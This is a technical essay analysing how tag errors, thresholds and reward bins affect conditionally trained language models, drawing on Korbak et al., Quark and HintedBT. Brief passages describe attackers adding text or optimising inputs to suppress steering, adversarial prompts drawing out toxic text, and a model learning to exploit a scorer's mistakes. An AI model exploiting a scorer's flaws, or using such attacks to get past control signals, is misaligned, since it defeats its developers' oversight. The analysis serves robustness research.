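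Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model, yes-or-no questions after showing it up to 128 answers typical of some character, such as a psychopath. They also pushed the model towards or away from that character by adding a vector to its internal activity. In their account, the vector changes the starting odds and the examples supply evidence, so the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the probability of in-character answers in held-out conditions, with a correlation of 0.98. As the number of examples grew, the answers changed slowly at first, then switched over a short range, and the vector changed how many examples this took.

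The vector has the same role as a tag in conditional training, although they did not study tags. In their results, evidence also grew more slowly than the number of examples, a departure from the ideal calculation that favours the tag. If tagged models discount repeated evidence similarly, a long bad opening would have less influence than multiplying its token probabilities suggests.

### One tag per document or one per sentence

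So far, each document has carried one tag. Korbak and colleagues tagged individual sentences instead and found that this worked substantially better than coarser tags. Whether a tag covers a sentence or a whole document changes how a labeling error shows up in the model's output.

Suppose each sentence is good or bad independently of its neighbours, and 2% of the sentences tagged good are really bad. A passage of 25 sentences, each written under its own good tag, has a 40% chance of containing at least one bad sentence. If the tags instead cover whole documents and 2% of those are wrong, 2% of passages are bad throughout and the rest are clean. The share of bad sentences is the same in both cases, but a developer who discards any passage containing a bad sentence would lose 40% of the output in the first case and 2% in the second.

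Bad sentences usually cluster, however. At the opposite extreme, every sentence in a document belongs to the same class. Repeated tags are then repeated measurements of one thing, and their value depends on whether the tagger's errors are independent. With a 5% flip rate and independent errors, each good tag divides the odds of a bad document by 19, so three in a row divide them by 6,859. If a tagger that misreads one sentence of a document misreads them all, the second and third tags add nothing. The table shows both cases and one in between, in which the tagger misreads 1% of documents from beginning to end and makes its other errors independently:

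| Good tags in a row | Independent errors | 1% of documents misread throughout | All errors persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 361 | 78 | 19 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 87 | 19 |

Each entry is the factor by which the tags reduce the odds of bad text. A small share of persistent errors removes most of the benefit of repeating tags. The misses described earlier, such as contempt expressed without insults, probably persist because they come from how an author writes. In such documents, veiled abuse appears under an unbroken run of good tags, so repeating the good tag during generation does not steer a model trained on them away from it.

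Repeating the tag helps only if the developer also supplies the tags during generation. Korbak and colleagues supplied only the first tag for toxicity and personal information. For Python code, they let the model produce a good tag before each new line and removed the tags from the finished code. They used the two methods on different tasks, so their results don't show how much each additional tag helps.

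### A control signal that the text cannot change

Tags normally sit in the same stream of tokens as the text they describe, but Castillo and colleagues built a model that separates the two. An encoder network reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should have or lack. A decoder network writes the text and can use the encoder's output at every layer. Nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so a hostile prompt can't change how the encoder reads the control signal.

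They tested this by steering a three-billion-parameter model towards 50 concepts, such as rental services or ecological interactions, while an automated attacker added text to the user's request to suppress the concept. Another language model scored how much of the concept remained. The model kept 92% of its concept score when the signal in its separate channel came from examples, and 88% when it came from a one-sentence description. Two open models of similar size, steered by an instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%.

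Those two models had not trained on steered text, which accounts for part of the difference. A third model, which the researchers trained to follow steering instructions in its prompt, kept 85%. The separate channel had a clearer advantage against a stronger attacker that could optimise the model's input numerically instead of writing words. Against this attacker, the separate channel kept 81%, while models trained to follow signals in the prompt kept 33% to 42%.

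A smaller experiment used control models trained with the same data and recipe but without the channel. These kept a similar share of their steering under attack, but their steering was weaker to begin with. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model with the channel scored at least 1.25 after every attack when steered from examples, and a control model of the same size scored at most 0.83.

These results support the view that context competes with the control signal, and that the signal holds up better when the text can't overwrite it. They don't show that the separate channel was the cause, because the signal was also renewed about every two sentences. Castillo and colleagues also didn't vary the error rate of their labels. By the mixture argument, a separate channel would not correct wrong labels. If some of the training text under a "good" signal was bad, the decoder has learned a mixture of good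 and bad text under that signal, and the context can still shift the weights within it.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

The ideal model has learned every probability exactly, including the 50 in 94,100 chance of a bad document. Real models are least accurate on rare text. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared the probabilities that networks gave to sentences with the true probabilities, which were known for the language it used. The networks underestimated the probability of sentences in the language, especially rare ones, and overestimated that of malformed sentences. On that evidence, a model may write bad text under a slightly contaminated good tag less often than the contamination rate implies.

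Smoothing weakens the tag. A neural network gives every possible token some probability, and it uses the same parameters for text under both tags, so what it learns under one can leak into the other. Suppose the tags are perfect, but leakage gives bad text a probability of 0.01% under the good tag. An opening 1,000 times more likely in bad text than in good text would then raise the probability of a bad continuation to 9%, compared with zero for an ideal model. This may partly explain why adversarial prompts could still elicit toxic text from Korbak and colleagues' models, whose tags contained no errors by the scorer's standard.

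Sampling settings can hide rare text again. Korbak and colleagues generated text with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens. If two candidate words have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the rarer one to 0.14%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability and discards the rest. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes this trimming as a way to undo the network's smoothing and recover the training distribution. It also warns that the effect on whole texts is very hard to work out, including which kinds or sources of language are excluded.

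When a good tag is contaminated, trimming should stop many bad texts at their first unusual word, so unprompted samples look cleaner than the distribution the model has learned. Trimming helps much less when the user supplies that word. After an opening that raises the probability of a bad continuation to 35%, the bad words are no longer rare enough to trim.

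## What the threshold ablations in pretraining with human feedback show

Korbak and colleagues call their approach *pretraining with human feedback* because scores for human preferences shape the model from the start of training. In their threshold ablations, they trained models with several thresholds for the good tag. Changing the threshold changes the tags only on sentences that score between the old threshold and the new one, while random errors can change the tag on a sentence with any score. These two kinds of change affect a model differently, and the published measurements don't separate their effects or show how well training works when tags are randomly wrong.

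### The models and their scores

The experiments date from early 2023. The models had 124 million parameters, about 1/1,400 as many as GPT-3, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that scaling laws of the time recommended for that size. The text for the toxicity and personal information experiments came from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, and the Python code came from GitHub.

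| Task | Unit with its own tag | Scorer | Score needed for the good tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Sentence | Detoxify: probability that the text is toxic | 0.00056 or less |
| Personal information | Sentence | Scrubadub: names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character | 0 |
| Python style | Line of code | pycodestyle: violations of the PEP 8 style guide per character | 0 |

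The thresholds for personal information and Python style are as strict as possible. One detected name in a sentence, or one misplaced space in a line of code, is enough for the bad tag. The 1% of sentences or lines without a tag were chosen at random, so the results don't show whether it helps to leave doubtful sentences untagged.

Korbak and colleagues averaged toxicity over 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens to get the scores given earlier, 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 under the good tag. For personal information, the tagged model scored 0.0013 with tags throughout training, but a worse 0.0018 with tags only in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. With tags throughout, scores were still falling when training ended, so these models had probably not learned everything they could from the tags.

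The good tag also helped against hostile prompts. Over ten rounds, another language model searched for prompts that would draw out toxic text or personal information. The tagged models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than the standard models', but were still rising in the last round.

The average toxicity under the good tag, 0.0011, is about twice the maximum allowed for a sentence with that tag. An ideal model would stay below that maximum. Three things may explain the difference. The scorer rated single sentences in the training data but whole passages in the output. Only the first sentence of each passage had a tag in front of it. And a few toxic passages can raise the average far above the typical score. So even the best of these results doesn't show what a model that had learned the tags perfectly would write.

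### Which side of the line is good

The published toxicity threshold seems inconsistent with the paper's definition of reward. A sentence's reward is minus its probability of being toxic, so it lies between −1 and 0. The sentence gets the good tag if its reward is at least t, but the paper lists t as positive, at 0.00056. Taken literally, this threshold would give the whole corpus the bad tag, because no reward can be above 0.

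The documentation of the code, *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (tomekkorbak, 2023), defines the toxicity score as the probability itself, without a minus sign, and the configuration of the published toxicity model, *hungry_saha*, sets a positive threshold of 0.00056. This threshold therefore appears to be a ceiling on the probability of toxicity, which corresponds to −0.00056 on the reward scale. The threshold for the other two tasks is zero, so the sign makes no difference.

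Korbak and colleagues told readers online that they had chosen cautious thresholds, so only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good tag and the rest got the bad one. This is consistent with a ceiling close to zero for the good tag.

According to the ablation's caption, a higher threshold means fewer good tags. This is true on the reward scale, where raising t from −0.00056 to −0.0003 excludes more sentences, but on the probability scale the same change lowers the threshold from 0.00056 to 0.0003. Below, a "strict" threshold is one that gives few sentences the good tag, and a "lax" threshold gives it to many.

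### What the ablation plotted

The ablation figure has one panel for conditional training and one for filtering, which deletes documents whose average score is worse than the threshold. Each panel plots the misalignment score and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3 at each threshold, and lower is better for both. The misalignment score is the average score that the task's scorer gives to the model's output. Korbak and colleagues used the KL divergence as a stand-in for general ability, and estimated it by comparing the probabilities that GPT-3 and the trained model gave to 4,096 texts written by GPT-3. Brighter points mark stricter thresholds. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's doctoral thesis, includes the same ablation.

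The figure has separate panels for the two methods but not for the three tasks, and its caption doesn't name a task, so it doesn't show a trend for each task. In the appendix, Korbak and colleagues say it shows how the threshold affects the trade-off between alignment and capability, but they don't say in which direction. The scores marked on the axis for conditional training run from 0.003 to 0.006, several times higher than the final scores for toxicity and personal information, so the points probably don't represent those finished models.

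Their final choices of threshold give better evidence. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each threshold they considered, then picked the threshold with the best combination of misalignment score and KL divergence. They chose the strictest possible threshold for two tasks and a very strict one for toxicity. This suggests that strict thresholds did well among those they tried, though their tables list only the thresholds they chose.

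Another released toxicity model, kejian's *cpsc-bincond*, used a threshold of 0.00078, about 40% higher, but its page lists no toxicity scores to compare. Even with scores, a difference in toxicity could not be attributed to the threshold alone, because the model also trained on less text (2.8 billion tokens) and left 2% of sentences untagged instead of 1%.

Even a comparison that varies only the threshold changes two things at once. A stricter threshold makes the text under the good tag safer, but it also leaves less of it. If 5% of sentences get the good tag and they are of average length, the model has about 170 million tokens of good text to learn from. At 1%, it would have 33 million. A model might do worse with the stricter threshold because it had too few good examples, even if they contained nothing bad.

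### Moving the line and flipping tags at random

A small calculation shows how different the two kinds of retagging are. Suppose texts have quality scores spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and those above 0.5 get the good tag. The table compares this tagging with two other thresholds, random errors, and a slightly inaccurate scorer, assuming the model has learned its tags perfectly.

| How the texts get their tags | Tags that differ from the first row | Mean score, good tag | Mean score, bad tag | Gap |
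|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Threshold at 0.3 | 20% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Threshold at 0.5, then a random fifth of tags flipped | 20% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Threshold at 0.5, with each score off by up to 0.2 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the tags on a fifth of the texts but leaves the gap between the two tags' averages at 0.5. The retagged texts were the lowest-scoring good texts and are now the highest-scoring bad ones, so both averages rise by 0.1. In general, with a threshold at t, the average is (1 + t)/2 under the good tag and t/2 under the bad tag, so the gap is 0.5 for every t.

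Flipping a random fifth of the tags puts texts from the whole range under each tag. The average under the good tag becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, the average under the bad tag becomes 0.35, and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

A threshold ablation would therefore be a misleading test of the retained share. If the true line between good and bad text is at 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 gives no bad text the good tag, but 29% of the text under the bad tag is really good. The retained share is then 0.71, which predicts a gap of 0.36 between the two tags' mean scores, but the actual gap is 0.50. The formula fails because the errors depend on the text. It would still correctly predict the gap in the share of texts that score below 0.5, since that share doesn't depend on how far below the line a text is.

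Inaccurate scores produce another kind of borderline error. In the last row of the table, the scorer adds a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2 to every score. Only texts within 0.2 of the threshold can get the wrong tag, and those closest to it are most at risk. One text in ten gets the wrong tag, but the gap shrinks by only about 5%. If the same number of errors fell at random, it would shrink by 20%.

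The table also shows that measuring output only under the good tag isn't enough to distinguish a low threshold from random tag errors. The average under the good tag is 0.65 both when the threshold is 0.3 and when it is 0.5 with a fifth of the tags flipped. The average under the bad tag would distinguish the two cases, because it is 0.15 in the first and 0.35 in the second.

The worst samples would also help distinguish a lax threshold from random label errors. With the lax threshold, no text scoring below 0.3 gets the good tag. With random errors, 12% of the texts tagged good score below 0.3, so a batch of 25 samples would have a 96% chance of containing at least one. Korbak and colleagues measured the worst of 25 samples for their main models, but the ablation figure shows averages.

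The KL axis can't separate the two causes either. For an ideal model with one tag per text, Bayes' rule gives

P(text | good tag) = P(text) × P(good tag | text) / P(good tag)

Compared with an untagged model, each GPT-3 text adds the logarithm of P(good tag) / P(good tag | text) to the sum being averaged. If the rule never gives a text the good tag, an ideal model gives that text zero probability under the good tag, and the divergence is infinite. With real networks it stays finite because they give every text some probability.

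Random errors reduce this penalty. Suppose 5% of texts should get the good tag and 1% of all tags are flipped at random. Then 5.9% of texts carry the good tag, and a text that should get the bad tag has a 1% chance of getting the good one. The penalty for that text is log(0.059/0.01), or 1.8 nats. So random errors can make a model look more capable by this measure while its output gets more toxic. A sufficiently lax threshold has the same two effects, because the good tag then covers nearly the whole corpus.

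Korbak and colleagues point out another weakness of the KL divergence as a measure of ability. It favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, and a model can move away from GPT-3 without getting worse at useful tasks. After further training on a set of language-understanding tests, their model trained with toxicity tags averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the standard model.

### A strict line is more fragile

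Real toxicity scores cluster near zero rather than spreading evenly. Consider a corpus of 100 sentences in which 5 score 0, 90 score 0.001 and 5 score 0.3, where lower is better. A lax threshold gives the bad tag to only the 5 worst sentences, while a strict one gives the good tag to only the 5 best. The numbers are again for an ideal model.

| How the sentences get their tags | Mean toxicity, good tag | Mean toxicity, bad tag | Gap |
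|---|---|---|---|
| Lax line | 0.0009 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| Strict line | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Lax line, then 5% of tags flipped at random | 0.0018 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Strict line, then 5% of tags flipped at random | 0.0084 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Switching from the lax threshold to the strict one changes the tags on 90 of the 100 sentences. The text tagged good becomes less toxic, even though the gap between the two tags shrinks to about an eighteenth of its size. By contrast, flipping just 5% of the tags at random nearly doubles the toxicity of the text tagged good.

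Random errors do far more harm when the threshold is strict. With no errors, the strict threshold gives a cleaner good tag than the lax one, but with 5% of tags flipped, its good tag is more than four times as toxic. Good sentences are rare under the strict threshold, so even a small fraction of the many bad sentences can make up a large share of the text tagged good. The errors therefore mostly contaminate the good tag. When bad text is rare, as in the earlier web-text examples, they mostly dilute the bad tag instead.

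A developer who compared only these two lines, with no random errors, would choose the strict one for its cleaner output. That choice could be wrong if something corrupts the corpus's tags after scoring, such as a bug that shifts them onto neighbouring sentences.

### Blind spots shared by the tagger and the test

As described earlier, classifiers mostly make text-dependent errors, and a model learns these along with the rest of the tagging rule.

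In the personal-information task, Korbak and colleagues counted names of people, places and organisations as personal information, along with email addresses and credit card numbers. If the software recognises "Paris" as a place, a sentence about the weather in Paris gets the bad tag. Because the threshold is zero, harmless text around the name doesn't change the tag. A model trained on these tags should learn to avoid place names under the good tag. This would count as success when the software scores the model's output, though most people wouldn't regard the weather in Paris as private.

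The toxicity scorer was trained mostly on short online comments, so Korbak and colleagues split their documents into sentences before scoring them. Splitting corrects the mismatch with the training data in length but not in subject matter, and it removes the surrounding sentences that might show whether a remark is an insult or a quotation.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents. Fifty contain blunt insults, 50 contain veiled contempt, 50 are harmless but use words that often appear in insults, and the remaining 850 are plainly harmless. A classifier that relies on particular words flags the blunt insults and the harmless documents that use those words, but misses the veiled contempt. The bad tag then covers 100 documents, 50 of them harmless, and the good tag covers 900, 50 of them contemptuous.

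An ideal model trained on these tags reproduces the mixture of good and bad text under each one. If the same classifier judges the output, it flags everything under the bad tag and nothing under the good tag, a gap of 100 percentage points. Human readers would call 50% of the text under the bad tag bad, and 5.6% of the text under the good tag, a gap of 44 points and less than half of what the classifier measures.

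Using the same classifier to tag the documents and judge the output can reveal random errors in the tags, but not the classifier's own mistakes. If a fault flipped 5% of the tags after the classifier had assigned them, some documents it scores as bad would carry the good tag, and some it scores as good would carry the bad one. The classifier would detect the effects of both errors in the output, and the gap it measured would fall from 100 points to 67.

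Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to tag the training data and to evaluate the models, including in the ablation. This is least of a problem for Python style, where the aim is to follow a published style guide and a program can check most of the rules directly. Even so, whether a line breaks a rule can depend on the lines before it, so an identical line of code may get the good tag in one file and the bad tag in another. For toxicity, human readers might see less improvement than Detoxify's scores suggest. Changing the threshold can't show how much less, because it doesn't reveal insults that Detoxify scores at almost zero.

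In their online post, Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers and rule-based scorers are limited and that a model can exploit their mistakes. They suggest training better scorers. Those would make fewer mistakes, but finding the remaining ones would still require an independent judge.

### Output under the bad tag

Measuring the steerability gap requires samples from both tags, but the published results for conditional training cover only the good tag. In the *hungry_saha* configuration, the prompted and unprompted test samples and the KL measurement all use the good tag. The paper compares the good tag with a standard model, which shows how much cleaner the output became but not how much the outputs of the two tags differ.

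A reader asked online whether anyone had tried the bad tag, and Korbak and colleagues replied that they had. They said the models tended to write toxic text, but not always, because the tag covered 95% of sentences. They gave no scores and said they had not systematically compared the model's abilities under each tag.

Their numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a standard model writes the same mixture of text as a tagged model would if each tag came up as often as it did in training. The standard model's average toxicity would then be

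0.0141 = 0.05 × 0.0011 + 0.95 × (average under the bad tag)

This gives 0.0148 under the bad tag, only 5% above the standard model. The estimate ignores the sampling settings and treats each passage as having a single tag, so the true figure could differ. But it shows how a good tag can greatly reduce toxicity while the bad tag barely raises it. If 95% of the corpus is tagged bad, text with that tag is nearly the same as ordinary text.

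By the same estimate, if 1% of tags were flipped at random, sentences that belong under the bad tag would make up 16% of those tagged good. An ideal mixture would then have an average toxicity of about 0.84 × 0.0011 + 0.16 × 0.0148 = 0.0033, three times the reported score. At a 5% flip rate, half the sentences tagged good would belong under the bad tag, and the average would be about 0.008. A slightly laxer threshold that let in just as many extra sentences would do much less harm, because those sentences would all score only a little above 0.00056.

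Korbak and colleagues' ablation supports treating the threshold as a setting that affects the balance between cleaner output and general ability. It doesn't test this prediction about random errors. Testing it would require training several models with the same threshold but different shares of randomly flipped tags, sampling from each model with both tags, and scoring the samples with a judge that wasn't used for the tagging.

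## Several reward levels: confusion between adjacent bins in Quark

With only two tags, a sentence just over the toxicity threshold gets the same tag as the worst sentence in the corpus. Sorting texts into several score bands, each with its own tag, keeps more of the scorer's information but also creates more ways to mislabel a text. Most of the extra mistakes are small, because a slightly inaccurate score usually puts a text in the band next to the right one. This *adjacent-bin confusion* weakens control much less than the same number of random errors would.

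### How Quark trains a model

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, built a training method around such bands, which they call quantiles and which are called bins here. The method starts from a finished language model and a set of prompts, and repeats a loop:

1. The model writes a continuation of each prompt.
2. A scorer gives each continuation a reward, and the text joins a growing pool.
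3. A program sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into K bins of equal size.
4. The model trains on texts from every bin. Each text has a *reward token* in front of it that states its bin.
5. The model writes new continuations under the token for the top bin, and the loop returns to step 2.

The bins are relative, so with five of them, the top token marks the best fifth of the current pool, and that standard rises as the pool improves. Equal bins also avoid the uneven contamination that rare bad text causes with two tags. Every token covers the same number of texts, so the average contamination rate across tokens equals the share of texts in the wrong bin.

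Training on its own output could make the model's language worse, so step 4 includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. At each token of a text, the training objective subtracts β times the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the new model's. For an ideal model, this penalty has the same form as a labelling error. Write P_k for the next-token distribution in bin k after a given context, and P_0 for the original model's. The objective is highest when

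p(next token | context, reward token k) = (P_k + β × P_0) / (1 + β)

Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so about 5% of the original model's behaviour remains under every reward token, even if every text is in the right bin. They found that a larger β made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic, as we would expect from this formula.

Quark's toxicity experiment used GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 85,000 training prompts and K = 5. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. Over 8,000 training steps, the model added new samples to the pool 16 times. The test used 10,000 harmless-looking prompts, with 25 continuations of each. The original model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and the trained model did so for 3.5%. The average toxicity of the worst continuation fell from 0.527 to 0.196. PPO, then a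 leading reinforcement-learning method, reached 4.4% and 0.218.

Perspective API scored both the training rewards and these results, so its errors affect both. Human raters also compared outputs for 100 prompts, and they rated Quark's text as less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. This supports the direction of the result, though the raters saw only text generated with the top reward token.

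### The mixture formula for K tags

The two-tag mixture extends to any number of tags. Let C(j, k) be the share of texts under tag j that truly belong in bin k. These shares form a table called a *confusion matrix*, and each of its rows adds up to 1. If the misplaced texts are a random sample of their true bin, then

P(text | tag j) = Σ_k C(j, k) × P(text | true bin k)

Averages mix in the same proportions, as they do with two tags.

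In the simplest case, a share ε of every bin is misplaced and spreads evenly over the other K − 1 bins. If m_j is the true average of bin j, the average under tag j is

(1 − ε) × m_j + ε/(K − 1) × (sum of the other bins' averages)

The sum of the other averages is the total minus m_j. Substituting this leaves m_j multiplied by 1 − ε − ε/(K − 1), plus an amount that is the same for every tag and cancels when one tag is subtracted from another. So uniform misplacement shrinks every gap between tags, including the gap from top to bottom, by the factor

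1 − εK/(K − 1)

With K = 2, this is the familiar 1 − 2ε. With K = 5 and 20% of texts in the wrong bin, it is 0.75. The gap disappears when ε reaches (K − 1)/K, the error rate of a tagger that picks bins at random.

### Misplacing texts by one bin

Now suppose that 20% of texts are still misplaced, but each lands only one bin away. Assume that the property follows a normal distribution, with bin averages measured in standard deviations from the corpus mean. Each bin swaps 12.5% of its texts with each neighbour. The five bins form four neighbouring pairs, and each pair moves 12.5% of a bin in both directions, so the misplaced texts add up to one whole bin, or 20% of the corpus.

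| Tag | No errors | 20% misplaced uniformly | 20% misplaced by one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Second | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | −0.53 | −0.40 | −0.57 |
| Bottom | −1.40 | −1.05 | −1.29 |
| Top-to-bottom gap | 2.80 | 2.10 | 2.58 |

Adjacent-bin confusion leaves 92% of the top-to-bottom gap, compared with 75% for uniform errors. The gap between the top tag and the second shrinks by 17%, while the gap between the second and the middle grows. This happens because the texts that move into the second bin from the top are further from its average than those that move in from the middle.

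The two kinds of error differ even more in their effect on the worst samples. With uniform errors, 5% of the texts under the top tag belong in the bottom bin, so an ideal model would have a 72% chance of writing at least one bottom-bin text in 25 samples. With adjacent-bin confusion, that chance is zero because no bottom-bin text gets the top tag.

For a lopsided property such as toxicity, suppose that 5% of a corpus is toxic, all of it in the bottom bin, and the other four bins are equally clean. Swapping texts among those four bins doesn't change the toxic share under any tag. If neighbouring bins swap 12.5% of their texts as before, the toxic share under the bottom tag falls from 25% to 21.9%, and the top tag remains clean. Uniform errors at the same overall rate would lower the toxic share under the bottom tag to 20% and raise it to 1.25% under the top tag.

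### Bins cut from a noisy score

The 12.5% swap rate was arbitrary. In practice, texts land in the wrong bin because of errors in their scores, and larger errors can move a text further from its correct bin.

Let T be the true property and S the score, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, as they are if the score is the true property plus normally distributed noise. A text with score s then has an expected true value of ρs, which is closer to average than s because extreme scores are partly noise.

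A bin contains the texts whose scores fall in some range, so the bin's average true value is ρ times its average score. With a perfect scorer, the average true value of the same bin would equal its average score. Every gap between two bins therefore shrinks by exactly ρ, regardless of how many bins there are. The table gives the top-to-bottom gap in standard deviations for ρ = 0.8:

| Bins | Gap, perfect score | Gap, ρ = 0.8 | Texts in the wrong bin | Gap left if those errors were uniform |
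|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 20% | 59% |
| 5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 53% | 33% |
| 10 | 3.51 | 2.81 | 73% | 19% |

With ten bins, nearly three-quarters of the texts are in the wrong bin, but the tags still keep 80% of their gap. A developer who used that error rate in the uniform formula would conclude that the tags were almost useless.

With finer bins, more texts land in the wrong bin because the boundaries are closer together while the scoring errors stay the same size. Finer bins also widen the gap, because the top tenth of a corpus is more extreme than the top fifth. With this scorer, ten bins give about the same gap (2.81) as five bins would with a perfect scorer (2.80).

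Even an estimate based on the full confusion matrix understates how much control is left. At K = 5, about 65% of the texts under the top tag belong there, 25% belong in the second bin, 8% in the middle one, 2% in the fourth and 0.2% in the bottom one. Weighting the bins' true averages by these shares predicts that 73% of the gap survives, but the correct figure is 80%. The prediction is too low because it treats misplaced texts as typical of their own bins, while the texts that slip from the second bin into the top one tend to be the second bin's best.

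For a tagger with a roughly continuous score, the correlation between the score and the true property is more informative than the share of texts in the wrong bin, because that share also depends on where the bin boundaries lie. Changing the number of bins, K, can change the share a great deal even when the scorer stays the same.

### When finer bins backfire

The factor ρ is constant only if expected quality rises in proportion to the score, even at the highest scores. It doesn't when scoring errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible, because the highest scores then come mostly from errors.

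A scorer might, for instance, give a perfect score to any text that it can't parse. Suppose that it scores every other text correctly, that the unreadable texts are a random 1% of the corpus, and that the true property is normal. The table shows the true average of the top bin:

| Bins | Perfect scorer | Scorer with the 1% fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| 20 | 2.06 | 1.72 |
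| 50 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 0 |

With five bins, the faulty scores make up 5% of the top bin and do little harm. With 100 bins, they fill the top bin, so the top tag produces average text. About 20 bins works best here.

Quark's loop can make such a fault worse, because the model generates new samples conditioned on the top token. If the overrated texts share a feature that the scorer always overrates, the model learns to write more texts with that feature, the scorer overrates those too, and they come to make up most of the top bin. The model can't learn to reproduce the fault if the overrated texts have nothing in common. The calculation above leaves out this feedback because it describes a single sorting of a fixed corpus. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit the biases and limitations of Perspective API.

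### What Quark's ablations measure

Lu and colleagues tried between 2 and 10 bins. More bins lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse. They explain that a finer division makes the best bin better on average, which agrees with the calculation. The result fits the prediction that finer bins move the best and worst bins further apart, but a perfect scorer would produce the same trend. To estimate the loss from scoring errors, they would have needed to vary the errors or compare the bins with independent labels.

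Another ablation tracked the toxicity of each bin during training. Toxicity fell in every bin over time, and at every point it decreased steadily from the worst bin to the best. The figure probably shows text that the model wrote under each token, since the caption mentions the validation prompts. If so, the model did learn the order of the levels, at least as Perspective API measures toxicity. If the figure shows the pool instead, the order is guaranteed, because the pool is sorted by toxicity. Either way, the order doesn't show how much the bins overlap. In the example above, all five tags kept their order even with 53% of the texts misplaced.

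The ablation that looks most like a test of label errors concerns step 5 of the loop. Instead of always using the top token to write new samples, the model used a random one:

| Token used to write new samples | Bins used for training | Average worst toxicity in 25 samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Random | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| None (original model writes) | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
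| Top | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a larger model finds the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

The random tokens made the results much worse, but the training labels were as accurate as before. Perspective API scored each text after the model wrote it, and the sorting step chose a bin by that score, so a toxic text written under the top token would still go to a low bin. However, fewer of the new samples were good enough to improve the top bin. Letting the original model write the samples had nearly the same effect.

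Lu and colleagues didn't test label errors, which would have required shuffling some reward tokens after the sorting step and before training. They also didn't use any independent standard to measure how often texts were in the wrong bin. They ran too few repetitions to give error bars, so small differences between their settings may be due to chance.

The last row of the table helps show whether the lower bins are worth keeping. Training on the best bin alone gave the least toxic output but made the text far less fluent and much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the few texts in that bin.

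### Quality tags in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have used graded tags for longer, and some have compared their bins with human judgement. In *HintedBT*, Ramnath, Johnson and colleagues (2021) trained models to translate Hindi, Gujarati and Tamil into English. Much of their training data was synthetic, produced by another model that translated English sentences into those languages with varying quality. They used an automatic measure called LaBSE to score how similar in meaning the two sentences in each synthetic pair were, then divided the pairs into four equal bins and gave each bin a quality tag.

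Human raters then scored samples from each bin on a scale of 0 to 6. The Hindi averages were 4.05, 4.47, 4.53 and 4.87, from the lowest bin to the highest. Average ratings followed the bin order in all three languages, although LaBSE scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of individual pairs (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.40).

These figures allow a rough check of the noisy-score calculation. With four bins and a perfect score, the top-to-bottom gap would be 2.54 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the correlation, and by the spread of human ratings implied by their confidence intervals, gives a predicted gap in rating points:

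| Language | Correlation with human ratings | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.26 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Gujarati | 0.40 | 1.6 | 1.57 |
| Tamil | 0.31 | 1.2 | 2.55 |

The prediction is close for two languages but far too small for Tamil, where the lowest bin was rated 1.44, much worse than the others. The relationship between score and quality in Tamil was clearly not a straight line. The Tamil ratings are also somewhat inconsistent, because equal bins should reproduce the overall average, but the four bins average 2.9 and a sample of all the synthetic Tamil pairs averaged 3.5. The Gujarati ratings have a smaller mismatch of the same kind.

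Ramnath and colleagues also assigned the four tags at random. This is the point where the K-tag formula gives no gap at all, since a random choice among four bins is wrong 75% of the time. The tags then carry no information about quality, and the model should do about as well as one with a single tag on all the synthetic data. That is roughly what they found, using BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation:

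| Tags on the synthetic data | Hindi | Gujarati | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tags by quality | 31.2 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Four tags at random | 30.6 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| One tag for all | 30.2 | 17.0 | 16.0 |

For Tamil, random tags produced better translations than accurate ones, so the quality tags weren't helping there. The experiment tests only accurate and fully random tags, with no error rates in between, and it measures translation quality rather than how much the output differs between tags.

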